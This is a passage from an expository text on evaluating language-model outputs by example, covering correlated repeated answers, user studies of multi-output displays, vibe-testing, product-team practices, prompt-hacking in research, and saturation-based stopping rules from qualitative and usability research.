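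The display had no statistically significant effect on any of the ratings. The experiment could have missed smaller effects, because a comparison of two displays with 19 people can reliably detect only a shift of about two thirds of a standard deviation or more. Opposite effects may also have tended to cancel out when everybody was analysed together, since ten answers that agree should raise a person's trust and ten that conflict should lower it. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as showing that a single response fosters undue trust, but this was the experiment's hypothesis, and the ratings did not confirm it.

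The interviews are more informative. Several participants took agreement between answers as confirmation. One, who had seen ten answers about Jupiter with the same conclusion, said that in such a case "I wouldn't even check Google". Participants varied more in how they interpreted disagreement. One who saw conflicting answers to the logic puzzle concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another, given the lightbulb question, thought the varied answers made the model look knowledgeable, "whether some of the facts are true or not". Someone asking for advice said more answers increased their trust because they could always find something they approved of.

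It is sometimes reasonable to take varied answers as a sign of knowledge. Several people contributed to the lightbulb, so ten answers that credit different inventors may together give a better account than one. But if answers to the logic puzzle conflict, at least some of them must be wrong, and a reader can know this without solving the puzzle.

### Two passages or three

Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, ran a larger experiment that controlled which answers were right. They first looked at how ChatGPT's answers differ when someone asks again, rewords the question or asks whether the first answer was correct. In 60 pairs of answers, they found differences in the main answer, in the amount, content or depth of the supporting detail, and, most often, in wording alone.

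For the main study, the researchers recruited 252 people in the US and the UK and asked which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. They counted the United Kingdom as correct and edited real ChatGPT output into three passages that gave this answer and three that gave Germany, all matched in structure and detail. Each participant read one, two or three passages, and 14 groups of 18 people covered every possible sequence of right and wrong passages. Participants first gave their own answer, then read the passages, answered three comprehension questions and rated the AI's capacity on a seven-point scale.

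People who saw conflicting passages rated the AI lower, by about 0.16 standard deviations. The effect on comprehension is less clear, because average scores were similar whether the passages agreed or conflicted. A statistical model estimated that conflict improved comprehension by 0.13 standard deviations, but only after adjusting for other differences, including how many of the passages were right. Some adjustment makes sense, because people who had read more correct passages scored higher, and someone who understood a false passage could still lose marks. In separate analyses, the benefit held for people with two passages but not for those with three.

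Among people whose original answer differed from the AI's, 14 of the 15 who read a single passage switched to the AI's answer, as did 40 of the 42 who read two or three passages that agreed. Because nearly everyone who read a single passage switched, agreement between passages had little room to increase switching.

Conflicting passages made participants somewhat more independent. When three passages split two to one, 38 of the 54 people who had started with the minority answer switched to the majority answer. They switched about equally often whether the majority was right (27 of 38 people) or wrong (11 of 16). One participant felt confident "because Germany came out twice out of the three passages". So the third passage often decided people's answers, and it led 11 of them to give up a correct one.

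Lee and colleagues also resampled their data to simulate systems of different accuracy. Comprehension was better with two passages than with one at every accuracy level from 50% to 98%. It was worse with three, though the harm shrank as accuracy approached 100%. They suggest that readers of three passages skimmed or just counted how many passages gave each answer. They recommend showing one answer when a system is right more than 90% of the time, and two when it is less accurate.

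A single question about Nobel prizes is weak support for that claim, which also depends on how often two real answers would conflict. If a system were right 80% of the time and its answers were independent, two of them would differ in correctness 32% of the time. With a ρ of 0.8, they would differ only about 6% of the time. A second answer can make people read more carefully only if it disagrees with the first, and for many systems it rarely will.

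### When agreement is evidence

The participants who treated agreement as confirmation assumed that wrong answers vary more than right ones. This is often true, and a simple count shows how useful the assumption can be.

Suppose a manager asks an assistant 1,000 questions, and its first answer is right on 800 and wrong on 200. The manager then asks each question nine more times. The assistant repeats its first answer every time on 90% of the questions it first got right and 30% of those it first got wrong, so it gives unanimous answers to 780 questions, of which 720 are right and 60 are wrong. A unanimous answer is therefore right 92% of the time, up from 80% for all first answers. When any later answer differs, the first one is right only 36% of the time, so disagreement is a stronger signal than agreement. If the assistant repeated its wrong answers as often as its right ones, unanimous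 answers would be right 80% of the time, the same as first answers.

Correlation between repeated answers makes them a poor way to expose an error, as well as a poor way to estimate a failure rate. If the first answer is wrong, the chance that the second is wrong too is ρ + (1 − ρ) × the failure rate. For the system that is right 80% of the time, with a ρ of 0.8, that chance is 84%, so a manager who doubts a wrong answer and asks again will usually get another wrong one.

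Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often models repeat the same error. They asked models trivia and science questions, took each model's most likely answer, and generated 15 more with some randomness. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, errors that varied became much rarer as model size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. The models are from 2024, and newer ones may differ. But if the pattern holds, agreement between repeated answers becomes less useful as models improve, because models repeat a growing share of their remaining mistakes.

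Software that looks for disagreement between a model's answers can miss repeated errors, just as a person can. Tan and colleagues tested a method that groups a model's answers by meaning and flags those that scatter. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 to 0.92 at separating correct answers from varying errors, but 0.36 to 0.54 at separating them from self-consistent errors. The lower scores are expected almost by definition, because self-consistent errors don't scatter. More surprisingly, methods that used the model's word probabilities or internal activity also did worse on self-consistent errors than on varying ones.

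Rewording a question is a tougher check than repeating it, though some mistakes persist even then. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) took a catalogue of serious, clinician-confirmed medical mistakes and presented each situation in superficially different forms. Models that applied concepts more consistently across related prompts also tended to repeat the same mistake more often, even after allowing for their scores on medical tests. This association comes mainly from differences between models, so it can't show that making a given model more consistent would make it more dangerous. But it is a reason not to choose a medical model for the stability of its answers.

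The wrong answer can also be the more likely one. Swoopes and colleagues raise this as a question for future work, and one of their own displays is an example. It shows GPT-4's answers to a logic puzzle in which Keira is the oldest in her family, Clarissa is the youngest in hers, and each has a brother. The task is to say who has an elder brother, and the answer is Clarissa. Eight of the ten answers that the paper reproduces open by naming Keira, so a reader who skimmed the opening sentences and took the most common answer would have got it wrong. Two of those eight reason their way to Clarissa by the end.

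Agreement is better evidence when the answers come from sources that are unlikely to share a mistake. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which one Qwen model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, and found that a larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. Asking a second company's model is therefore a much better test of a doubtful answer than asking the first model again. It is still weaker than looking the answer up, because models learn from overlapping text and can pick up the same popular misconception. A second model would also fail on any question whose answer is only in the shop's own returns policy.

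### Reading fifty outputs at once

People who build products with language models often read far more than ten outputs. Gero, Swoopes and colleagues interviewed eight of them, including doctors, start-up founders and artists, for *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (2024). All eight read outputs by hand, in batches ranging from two or three to the thousand that one founder printed on paper. All said that automatic scores had not helped them develop their applications. Many pasted outputs into spreadsheets, where they were easier to read and share.

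The researchers built a display for tens to hundreds of outputs. It could lay them out in a grid and highlight exact matches, unusual words, or similarly worded sentences at similar points in different outputs. Another view listed those similar sentences together and greyed out the repeated words. Twenty-four graduate students tried the display and a plain list on two kinds of task. When they chose and edited one of nine draft emails, the display made no measurable difference, probably because nine emails are few enough to read in full. When they compared 25 outputs from GPT-3.5 with 25 from GPT-4, they listed more differences with the display and found the task easier. They also worked longer with it, 9.7 minutes against 8.8, which may explain part of the gain.

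Gero and colleagues counted the differences that participants wrote down, which doesn't show whether the models really differed. If two models each give a certain piece of advice in 40% of their answers, a set of 25 answers from each will still differ by five or more mentions about one time in five. A display that makes differences easier to see will also make these chance differences easier to see. Each comparison also used a single prompt. With a ρ of 0.8, fifty answers to one question give little more information about how a model handles questions in general than one independent example would.

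Later work has scored people's accuracy. Reif and colleagues interviewed 13 researchers, who often generated five to ten outputs to "get a feel" for a prompt. One researcher had recruited her husband and a student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times before she could automate the process. The team then built GROVE, which merges outputs into a graph where each output is a path and shared phrases are junctions. They compared it with a plain list in three online experiments.

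| Task | Participants analysed | More accurate view | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge which of two sets is more varied | 36 | Graph | 12 points |
| Answer questions about one set of 20 outputs | 26 | List | 6 points |
| Find specific differences between two sets of 20 | 40 | List | 10 points |

So a summary helps people judge how varied the outputs are, while reading the text is better for finding out what they contain. Most participants liked the idea of having both together, but the experiments didn't test the combination. *Visual Fingerprints for LLM Generation Comparison* (2026) summarises further, reducing repeated outputs to charts of their topics, style and structure, and illustrates the method with four usage scenarios.

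In the second and third GROVE experiments, the correct answers came from the outputs on the screen. The scores therefore measure how well people read a sample, not whether they know what it leaves out. Reif and colleagues warn that even hundreds of outputs can miss rare behaviour.

In a case study by Gero and colleagues, a participant working on a tool to give journalists feedback was used to looking at only a few outputs at a time. When she looked at 50, she found that her prompt had failed once, which mattered because a malformed output would break the web application she was planning. If the true failure rate was one in 50, a set of ten would have shown no failures 82% of the time. Even with 50 outputs, the Wilson interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.4% to 10%, and it applies only to the kinds of article she had tried.

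## Testing by example in everyday use and in product teams

The manager who typed ten questions into the support assistant and read the answers was evaluating it by example. Evaluation by example means judging a system by reading its outputs on a few chosen inputs, without a planned measurement. The manager didn't fix the number of questions beforehand, write down what would count as a failure, or draw the questions at random. Many people who use AI systems judge them this way, as do many who build products with them. Researchers have studied the practice among non-experts writing instructions for a chatbot, users choosing between models, and companies preparing a product for release.

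### Writing instructions for a recipe chatbot

In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) asked ten people with no expertise in AI to improve a chatbot that talks a cook through a recipe. Participants did this by editing its prompt, the written instructions that a language model receives. Their tool supported systematic testing, but they worked opportunistically, trying a wording, looking at what the bot did next and moving on. They tended to judge an instruction from a single try, treating it as a solution if it worked and as useless if it failed.

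Suppose one wording makes the bot behave as intended in 80% of conversations and another does so in 50%. Someone who tries each wording once has a 40% chance of seeing the better one work and the worse one fail, and a 10% chance of seeing the opposite. The other half of the time, both work or both fail, and the test gives no reason to prefer either.

Deleting a prompt instruction after one failure may do more lasting damage than accepting one after a single success. Each use of the bot tests the accepted instruction again and can reveal its faults, but a designer who deletes an instruction that would usually have worked never finds out.

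The participants worked with GPT-3, which is older than ChatGPT and followed instructions much less reliably than current models. If a model follows nearly every instruction, people who generalise from a single success will be wrong less often, but a single try is also less likely to reveal the failures that remain.

Practice without feedback doesn't seem to fix the problem. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) tested 20 people who were reasonably familiar with language models but new to labelling large amounts of text. They wrote instructions for a model to rate the sentiment of tweets on a five-point scale, read the ratings, and revised the instructions, with no correct ratings to compare against. After four or more rounds, only 9 had improved the model's accuracy, which is about what would happen if each person's revisions were as likely to hurt as to help. The participants had read many outputs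 but had no dependable way to tell which were wrong.

### Vibe-testing

Vibe-testing is evaluation by example in which users try a model on their own tasks and judge it by their own criteria. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, and 82% said they had done it. The figure can't be applied to AI users in general, because the researchers recruited on social media for a "Vibe-Testing AI Study" and 94% of the volunteers described themselves as technical or as AI experts. The survey's definition of vibe-testing was also wide enough to include people who test models without meaning to.

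When testing a model, nearly three quarters of respondents tried tasks from their own work, and 65% compared outputs from different models. Only 39% said they typically ran the same prompt again to see whether the answer changed. About half improvised their prompts for each new model, while 10% had a consistent set. In answer to a separate question, 18% said they had a "golden prompt", a single test they always use to judge a model quickly.

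Improvising makes it harder to compare models that come out months apart. A user who makes up five prompts for a model in spring and five different ones for its rival in autumn can't compare their answers to the same questions. Reusing a golden prompt allows that comparison but reduces the sample to one input.

The survey shows that vibe-testing is familiar to a technical group and how they go about it, but it had no question about how many prompts people try or what makes them stop.

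Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which they chose by vibe-testing, to pick out the individual tests, then checked the results by hand. They listed the ways in which vibe tests differ, based on the survey and these comparisons.

Seven of these are input dimensions, which describe what the tester asks: the type of task, its complexity, any real-world context, the role or audience the prompt sets, how much the prompt leaves unsaid, how strict its requirements are, and whether it includes material such as code or a document. The other eleven are output dimensions, which describe how the tester compares and judges the answers, including their correctness, clarity and tone, how tiring they are to read, how well they fit the tester's way of working, and how hard the model is to steer.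 None of the 18 covers how many inputs the tester tried, although one covers whether the tester repeated a prompt or tried variants.

The input dimensions determine which population of inputs a tester samples from, and the output dimensions determine what counts as a failure. Two careful testers can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same models without either being wrong. Readers of their reviews need to know which tester's tasks and standards are closer to their own.

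Public reviews may also mislead because people with one-sided results may be more likely to post them. If 1,000 people each compared two equally good models on five prompts, about 62 would see one model win all five by luck alone, with roughly half of these sweeps going to each model. If only those people posted reviews, readers would see confident verdicts that contradict each other and nothing from the 938 people with mixed results. Itzhak and colleagues chose their 40 reports for concreteness and variety, so the collection can't show how strong this effect is or how common any verdict is.

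### How personal prompts changed the preferred model

Itzhak and colleagues then automated vibe-testing to see whether personal prompts and criteria could change which model did better. They wrote profiles of four imaginary programmers and had a language model rewrite standard programming problems the way each might ask them. One problem, originally a single sentence, was to write a function that checks whether two numbers differ in exactly one bit. The beginner's version is a long paragraph that adds requests for explanations in basic Python, a recap and some small experiments to try afterwards.

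Two models answered each version. If only one passed the problem's correctness tests, that model won. Otherwise, a panel of language models judged which answer better suited the profile. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same company, on 100 problems. The neutral rewordings changed the phrasing without adding anything about the user.

| Profile | Original problem | Neutral rewording | Personalised prompt |
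|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner student | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

With the original problems, the smaller model won easily for three of the four profiles. Itzhak and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-5.1 often answered concisely, while GPT-OSS-20B explained its code like a tutor. GPT-5.1 gave explanations when the prompt asked for them. Personalisation also shifted results towards the larger model in a comparison of Gemini-3 Pro with Gemma-3 4B, but made much less difference between two Qwen models.

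The size of these shifts is uncertain. Both competing models were also on the panel of judges, and GPT-5.1 wrote the personalised prompts, although results were mostly similar when a Qwen model did the rewriting. The personalised prompts changed the length, context and requirements of a request at once. Six graduate students checked the verdicts on a sample of 32 comparisons. They agreed with the judges in 89% of comparisons on the original problems, but only eight of the 32 used personalised prompts, and the researchers call the human check on those inconclusive. The judges' preferences may therefore differ from those of real beginners.

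Even a much smaller shift would matter to anyone choosing a model from benchmark scores. A benchmark with thousands of questions can still be unrepresentative for a user who would never phrase requests that way. If the judges were right, a beginner who relied on the original problems would have chosen the model that lost on three quarters of the personalised ones, which is a good argument for testing with one's own prompts. But the experiment used 100 problems per profile, each with two personalised versions, and didn't test whether a person could find the same difference with five.

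### Vibe checks in product teams

Product teams have to judge a system on behalf of other people. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who work on products based on language models, in organisations of fewer than five to more than 500 employees. They stopped when new interviews added little, a rule called saturation. Twelve participants described "vibe checks", informal tests that usually come before any formal metric. One called them "irreplaceable", but only three could explain at all clearly what they did.

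Some had turned their checks into more structured tests:

- A designer working on a creative-writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, considered whether each line sounded like that character, and gave it a mark out of ten in a spreadsheet. She then compared the marks to see which prompt did best.
- A data scientist who builds tools for law enforcement tried a few prompts by hand to learn what to look for. He then generated a larger set of outputs with different prompts, models and settings, and asked users to rate them.
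- A researcher at an educational platform kept a list of the qualities that made him like or dislike an output. He gave the list to a language model, which pointed out strong and weak passages, and made the final decision himself.

The three tests address different weaknesses. The spreadsheet makes comparisons fairer because it tests every prompt on similar tasks, though one person still gives all the marks. The researcher's list makes the criteria explicit but doesn't set how many outputs he reads. The data scientist's method is the strongest because users rate different outputs from the ones that suggested the criteria, and they have no stake in the first impression. None of these methods makes the inputs representative, since the team still writes them.

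Eleven participants described attempts to build repeatable tests, and most said they hadn't got as far as they wanted. The problems participants reported included difficulty imagining what users would ask and testing only cases where everything goes as planned. One said some teams launch without evaluating at all. Van der Maden and colleagues relied on what people said they did, so the interviews can't show how many outputs anyone read or how often a vibe check missed a fault.

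### Results that nobody can act on

A structured test is of little use if the team doesn't know what to do with the result. Seventeen of the 19 participants had this difficulty, which van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap. One team showed its chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it patronising. The team accepted the criticism but couldn't tell from it whether to change the tone of the prompt, the length of the answers or the whole interaction.

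Scores can be just as hard to use. Another participant's team measured how well a product's answers were "grounded" in the documents customers supplied. When she asked what the team would do if the score was 0.5, the best answer she got was that they would monitor it for trends. Nobody would say whether a bad score could lead them to withdraw the product.

That team had a sample but no claim to test it against. Without a minimum score to reach, no number of outputs could be enough. If no score would have changed the decision about whether to keep the product, the measurement was also useless for that decision.

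Van der Maden and colleagues recommend finding the cause of a problem by changing one thing at a time and measuring the effect before the next change. This is sensible, but in small tests much of the measured effect will be chance. Suppose a team tests 20 random questions, edits the prompt and tests 20 new ones. If the edit does nothing and the failure rate stays at 15%, the second batch will still have at least two fewer failures one time in four. A team that keeps every edit followed by such an improvement will accumulate instructions that do nothing. Using the same questions before and after would reduce the noise, but the team might then fit the prompt to those questions.

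### Evaluation at Microsoft

Similar problems occur at Microsoft, which has far more resources. Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, interviewed 26 people there and emailed a survey to 12,878. They received 332 responses (under 3%), of which 182 covered work on language models. People with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

In the survey, 76.6% reported manual effort in evaluation and 46.5% reported that the choice of metrics tends to be ad hoc. Another 36.3% figure stands for agreement that many teams lack proper evaluation mechanisms or use them inconsistently. (Van der Maden and colleagues misquote two of these results, giving 76.6% as the share of effort that goes into manual testing and 36.3% as the share of teams that do have proper mechanisms.)

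Some of the disagreements within teams were about which claim they were testing. One interviewee said the hardest part was deciding "What is a bug?" Another described engineers who treated a benchmark like an ordinary software test, in which every case has to pass, and were alarmed by 63 failures that the interviewee considered acceptable. The engineers were testing the claim that the system never fails. A team testing a language model has to decide what failure rate is acceptable, and it can't judge 63 failures without knowing how many cases there were and how much harm each failure would do.

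About half of survey respondents saw a large disparity between metrics from pre-release tests and those from actual use. Unrepresentative test inputs are one likely reason. 42.1% of respondents said that test cases depended heavily on synthetic data, often written by language models, because access to real data was limited. Privacy rules also prevented developers from reading customers' conversations, so a team could have thousands of real outputs without being able to read any.

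All the teams that Nahar and colleagues interviewed released new features in stages, starting with a small group. One team learned from an early stage that its product "was not good". For the shop, a staged release could mean sending a random 5% of customer questions to the assistant for a month and having staff read every answer before it goes out. That would give about 100 real questions, and if the assistant answered them all well, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 3%. Microsoft's early stages used employees and customers who had joined an early-access programme. Neither group is typical of users, but both would try things that the developers hadn't thought of.

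### The case for informal judgement

Van der Maden and colleagues object to treating manual testing as a stopgap until better metrics arrive. They argue that informal judgement may be a necessary adaptation to language models, for four reasons:

1. Companies train models for general use, so a good benchmark score doesn't guarantee good performance in a particular product.
2. Outputs vary, and often there is no single correct answer. Users can reasonably disagree about whether a joke is funny or a reply is too formal.
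3. Familiar metrics no longer tell a team what to fix. In older machine-learning systems, a warning that the data had changed led to an obvious response, such as retraining the model.
4. New evaluation tools can take more effort to learn than they seem to be worth.

The first reason supports testing on the product's own tasks, and the second supports having people read the answers. Both are convincing, but neither justifies reading only ten answers or letting the people who built the product choose the questions. A team could make a proper measurement from subjective judgments by drawing 200 real questions at random and having customers judge the answers by feel.

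The third reason applies to informal judgement as well. "Patronising" was a valid complaint that no standard score would have produced, but the team still didn't know what to change. The fourth explains why teams keep using vibe checks, but a method can be popular because it takes little effort. Interviews can't show that vibe checks catch problems that metrics miss. Researchers would have to run both on the same product and see which faults each one finds before customers do.

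Users' sense that benchmarks miss something is weaker evidence than it seems, because small samples alone could make that feeling widespread. In the survey by Itzhak and colleagues, 86% said they had found a model significantly better or worse than its scores suggested. Some of those gaps must be real, because users' tasks can differ greatly from a benchmark's. But suppose a user's tasks match the benchmark perfectly, and they try ten prompts on a model that gets 85% of such prompts right. They will see seven or fewer good answers 18% of the time, and may well conclude that the score was too high. After trying ten such models, 86% of people would have had this experience at least once, though the exact match with the survey is a coincidence.

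### Prompt-hacking

The strongest criticism of informal testing concerns its use in research. *Prompting Considered Harmful*, a 2024 opinion article by the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris, compares careless prompting with p-hacking, in which researchers try one analysis after another until a result is statistically significant, then report only that one. Morris defines "prompt-hacking" by three practices: trying dozens or hundreds of prompts without reporting how many failed, not checking whether small changes to a successful prompt alter the result, and not checking whether the result holds for other models or when the prompt is repeated. People can do all of this without meaning to deceive anyone.

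*Risk or Chance?* (2024) had already used the term in HCI, warning that adjusting prompts could bias a model's outputs. In *Prompt-Hacking*, Kosch and Feger (2025) add the name "PARKing" ("Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes") for the practice of changing a prompt until its results fit what the researchers already believed. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that rerunning the published prompt on the same model may not expose the problem, because the researcher selected that prompt for its results and it may produce similar ones again.

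Suppose the shop's assistant fails on 20% of questions, and the manager keeps rewording its instructions without improving it. After each change, the manager tries ten new random questions and stops at the first perfect score. Each set of ten has an 11% chance of a perfect score. The chance of at least one perfect score is 68% within ten attempts and 90% within twenty. By then the manager has seen dozens of failures, but the last ten answers look the same as a perfect score from a good assistant tested once.

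If the manager uses the same ten questions every time, a perfect score will take longer to appear by luck alone, because the results are correlated from one test to the next. But the manager will also be writing instructions to fix the answers to those particular questions. Adding the bank-holiday opening hours to the prompt corrects the assistant's answer about opening hours without improving its answers about refunds. In both cases, the remedy is to finish editing and then test on questions that the manager didn't use to choose the prompt.

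The comparison with research has limits because product teams have a different aim. A researcher who uses a language model to classify survey answers is trying to learn about the people who gave them, and adjusting the prompt until it gives the expected result defeats that purpose. A product team is trying to build something that works, so rejecting forty prompts and keeping the forty-first is ordinary development. The team makes a mistake only if it also treats the outputs that led it to choose that prompt as evidence of how reliable the prompt is.

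The proposed remedies therefore differ in how well they suit product teams. Kosch and Feger advise researchers to avoid language models for most data analysis, which doesn't help a company whose product is a language model. Morris's suggestion that researchers report the prompts they discarded is easier to adopt. A colleague who hears that a prompt worked ten times out of ten will give that result much less weight after also hearing that thirteen earlier wordings failed.

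Preregistration, in which researchers publish their method before they see the results, could also work for a product. Morris suggests that prompts could be preregistered, and *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* proposes committing to a method before the next model is released. When the shop's supplier announces an update, the manager could write down the test questions and the required score before anyone sees the new version's answers.

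A fixed standard also guards against reaching a perfect score by dropping a criterion that an answer fails. For example, a manager who finds one of the ten answers too long may decide that length doesn't matter. This change may be sensible, since people often learn what they want by reading outputs, but the manager should then judge all ten again by the new standard.

Morris argues on logical grounds that prompt-hacking can lead to false conclusions, as do Kosch and Feger, but none of them measures how often it does. Morris calls for researchers to replicate important results to find out. The interviews with product teams show some of the conditions in which it could happen, such as informal criteria and repeated changes to prompts, but not how often a team released a bad product as a result.

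### Questions that a few chosen examples can answer

Whether informal testing is good enough depends on what the tester wants to know.

| Question | What a few chosen examples can show |
|---|---|
| What should we check for? | A good deal, because reading outputs brings up qualities that nobody had listed |
| Does the assistant have a particular suspected fault? | Often enough, if the fault is common on the inputs chosen |
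| Which of two very different models suits my work? | Usually enough, if the examples are typical of that work |
| Which of two similar models is better? | Very little |
| How often will it fail for customers? | Very little, because customers send a different mix of questions |
| Does it ever do something seriously harmful? | One example can prove that it does, but a clean run can't rule it out |

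Vibe-testing works best for choosing a model for personal use, because the user's own tasks are close to the inputs that matter and the user's own taste is the right standard. If someone would prefer model A's answer on 77% of their tasks, as in the beginner's result above (leaving ties aside), and they go with the majority after comparing the models on five typical tasks, they will choose A 92% of the time. If they would prefer A on only 58% of tasks, as the advanced developer did, they will choose it 65% of the time. That isn't much better than tossing a coin, but choosing the wrong model also matters less to them.

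For finding faults, chosen examples can be better than random ones. Ten questions drawn at random from the shop's mix have a 74% chance of including at least one that the assistant fails on. If a manager suspects that disputed charges are the weak point and asks ten questions about those, the chance of seeing a failure is 99%, because the assistant fails on 40% of them. The manager can't report 40% as the overall failure rate, which is about 13%.

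Choosing test questions based on a suspicion only helps if the suspicion is right. A manager might ask a chatbot ten questions about delivery times because a newspaper reported that another company's chatbot got them wrong. If the manager finds no errors, they may also feel reassured about disputed charges, which they haven't tested. A folder of customer emails is useful even without any statistics, because it contains questions the manager wouldn't have thought to ask.

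## Stopping when nothing new appears

Real customer questions reveal problems that nobody thought to test, but someone still has to decide how many to read. Suppose the shop tries the assistant on a small share of its customers and staff read every conversation. The early conversations contain many surprises, but by the fortieth the same mistakes keep coming back, and reading more starts to feel like a waste of time. Saturation is the point at which further examples reveal no new kinds of behaviour or failure. Many teams stop reading when they think they have reached it.

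Knowing the kinds of failure is different from knowing the failure rate. Suppose assistant A gets 30% of questions wrong, always by quoting last year's returns policy or inventing a delivery date. Anyone who reads thirty conversations will almost certainly see both mistakes, and will then see nothing new however many more they read. Assistant B gets only 3% wrong, but in a different way each time, so a hundred conversations would show about three failures, all different. Readers reach saturation quickly with A and may never reach it with B, although B is much better. Saturation is useful because a team can fix the failures it knows about, or write tests for them.

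### A rule from interview research

The rule comes from sociology, where Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss proposed it in 1967 as part of grounded theory, a method in which researchers build their categories from interviews and observations instead of starting with a hypothesis. Saunders, Sim and colleagues quote their definition in *Saturation in qualitative research* (2017), under which researchers stop when "no additional data are being found" that would develop a category. Glaser and Strauss added that researchers should first seek out groups that are as different as possible. A manager who reads forty questions about opening hours will also stop learning anything new, but only because the choice of questions was narrow.

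Later researchers changed the rule. Saunders and colleagues distinguish four versions, in which the researcher stops when each category is fully understood, when new categories stop appearing, when there are enough examples of categories chosen in advance, or just when interviewees start repeating each other. They also point out that any claim of saturation is a prediction about data nobody has collected, and the only way to test it is to collect more. Some researchers seem uneasy about this. In several studies that Saunders and colleagues cite, they declared saturation and then did a couple more interviews to make sure.

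Researchers have tried to estimate how many interviews it takes to reach saturation, the point at which nothing new appears. Braun and Clarke, in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, describe an interview study by Guest and colleagues in which 94% of the most common codes (labels for things interviewees said) had appeared by the sixth interview and 97% by the twelfth. Other researchers now cite the study to show that twelve interviews are enough, although Guest and colleagues had warned that their interviewees were fairly similar and their questions narrow. Common codes are also the most likely to appear early. Hennink and colleagues found that their list of codes had settled after nine interviews, but they needed 16 to 24 to understand some of the rarer, more abstract codes, and never fully understood others. A product team may likewise need several examples of a failure to find its cause,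 even though one is enough to name it.

### The discovery formula

HCI researchers turned the idea into a formula when they asked how many people should try out a design. A usability problem is something in the design that trips people up, such as a button they can't find. If a problem affects a share p of users, the chance that n randomly chosen users all miss it is (1 − p)^n, the same expression as for a run of good answers. The chance that at least one of them runs into it is therefore:

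1 − (1 − p)^n

In *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, Nielsen and Landauer (1993) fitted a curve of this form to 11 studies of software, in which either users tried the product or evaluators inspected it. On average, one person's chance of finding a given problem (p) was 0.31, which gives five people an 84% chance of finding it. For rarer problems, the same formula gives five people a much lower chance.

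| Share affected (p) | Chance of appearing in 5 examples | In 100 examples | Examples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 84% | Nearly 100% | 9 |
| 0.10 | 41% | Nearly 100% | 29 |
| 0.02 | 10% | 87% | 149 |
| 0.001 | 0.5% | 10% | 2,995 |

Nielsen and Landauer's fitted values varied widely around this average, from 0.12 for a suite of office programs to 0.58 for a telephone banking system inspected by the most expert evaluators. Problems within a single product also differ in how many users they affect. Suppose half of a product's problems affect 60% of users and the other half affect 2%, so that the average is still 0.31. Five users will find about 54% of these problems and fifteen will find 63%, whereas the formula with p at 0.31 predicts 84% and more than 99%. The common problems appear almost at once and then keep reappearing, which makes the search feel finished when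 nearly all the rare ones are still hidden.

### Are five users enough?

Nielsen (2000) turned the formula into popular advice. He estimated that finding practically all the problems would take about 15 users, but recommended splitting them into three tests of five, with a redesign after each. He also recommended including at least three users from every distinct group of customers, but many people remembered only the number five.

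Tests of websites soon produced evidence against that version. *Reviewing and Extending the Five-User Assumption* (Borsci, Macredie and colleagues, 2013) describes a study by Spool and Schroeder in which 49 people used four sites. It took considerably more than five users to find 85% of the problems. Perfetti's *Eight is Not Enough* describes a test by Spool's firm in which 18 people shopped for CDs at an online music store. They met 247 obstacles to buying, of which the first five people revealed only 35%. This must mean 35% of the 247, or about 86, because every user added more than five new obstacles. The firm estimated that the site had over 600 obstacles in all, so the first five users had found roughly one in seven.

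Perfetti adds that finding all the obstacles would have taken 90 users. That is probably too few. Assuming that every further user reveals five new obstacles gives about that number, but new obstacles normally become rarer as more users are tested. The explanation for the poor result seems right, though. Earlier studies had mostly given people the same few tasks in a simple program, while each of these shoppers wanted different music and looked for it in a different way. Customers who type whatever they like to a support assistant are much more like the music shoppers than the people in those earlier studies.

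In *Beyond the five-user assumption*, Faulkner (2003) tested 60 users and then drew random sets from them. Some sets of five found 99% of the problems and others only 55%. The worst set of ten found 80%, and the worst set of twenty found 95%. According to Human Factors International, the sets of five averaged 85%, almost exactly what the formula predicts. But a team runs only one set and can't tell whether it got a good one. The percentages are shares of the problems found by the 60 users, so they leave out any problem that all 60 missed.

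Supporters and critics of five-user tests were partly arguing about different decisions. Five users will usually reveal plenty to fix right away, and a team that tests again after every redesign loses little by stopping there. But testing five users can't show that few problems remain. In Nielsen and Landauer's medium-sized example, the benefit-to-cost ratio peaked at four evaluations, but further ones were still worth paying for up to the sixteenth, so even on cost grounds five isn't an obvious place to stop. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* gives the defensible version of the claim: five users find 85% of the problems that affect at least 31% of users on the tasks tested.

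In *Usability Myths Need Reality Checks*, Schroeder argues that the five-user assumption survived because it "reconciled test plans with testing budgets". Borsci and colleagues looked at 50 later works that cited Nielsen and Landauer, and found that 31 had simply adopted the assumption and 19 criticised it.

### Error analysis of logged interactions

People who build AI products have borrowed saturation directly from the social sciences. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach AI evaluation, call their version error analysis. It uses traces, each a complete record of one user's session with the product. *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) describes the method. Someone who knows the subject reads traces and writes free-form notes on what went wrong, then groups similar notes into named types of failure and counts each type. They advise beginners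 to note only the first failure in a trace, because one early mistake often causes several later ones.

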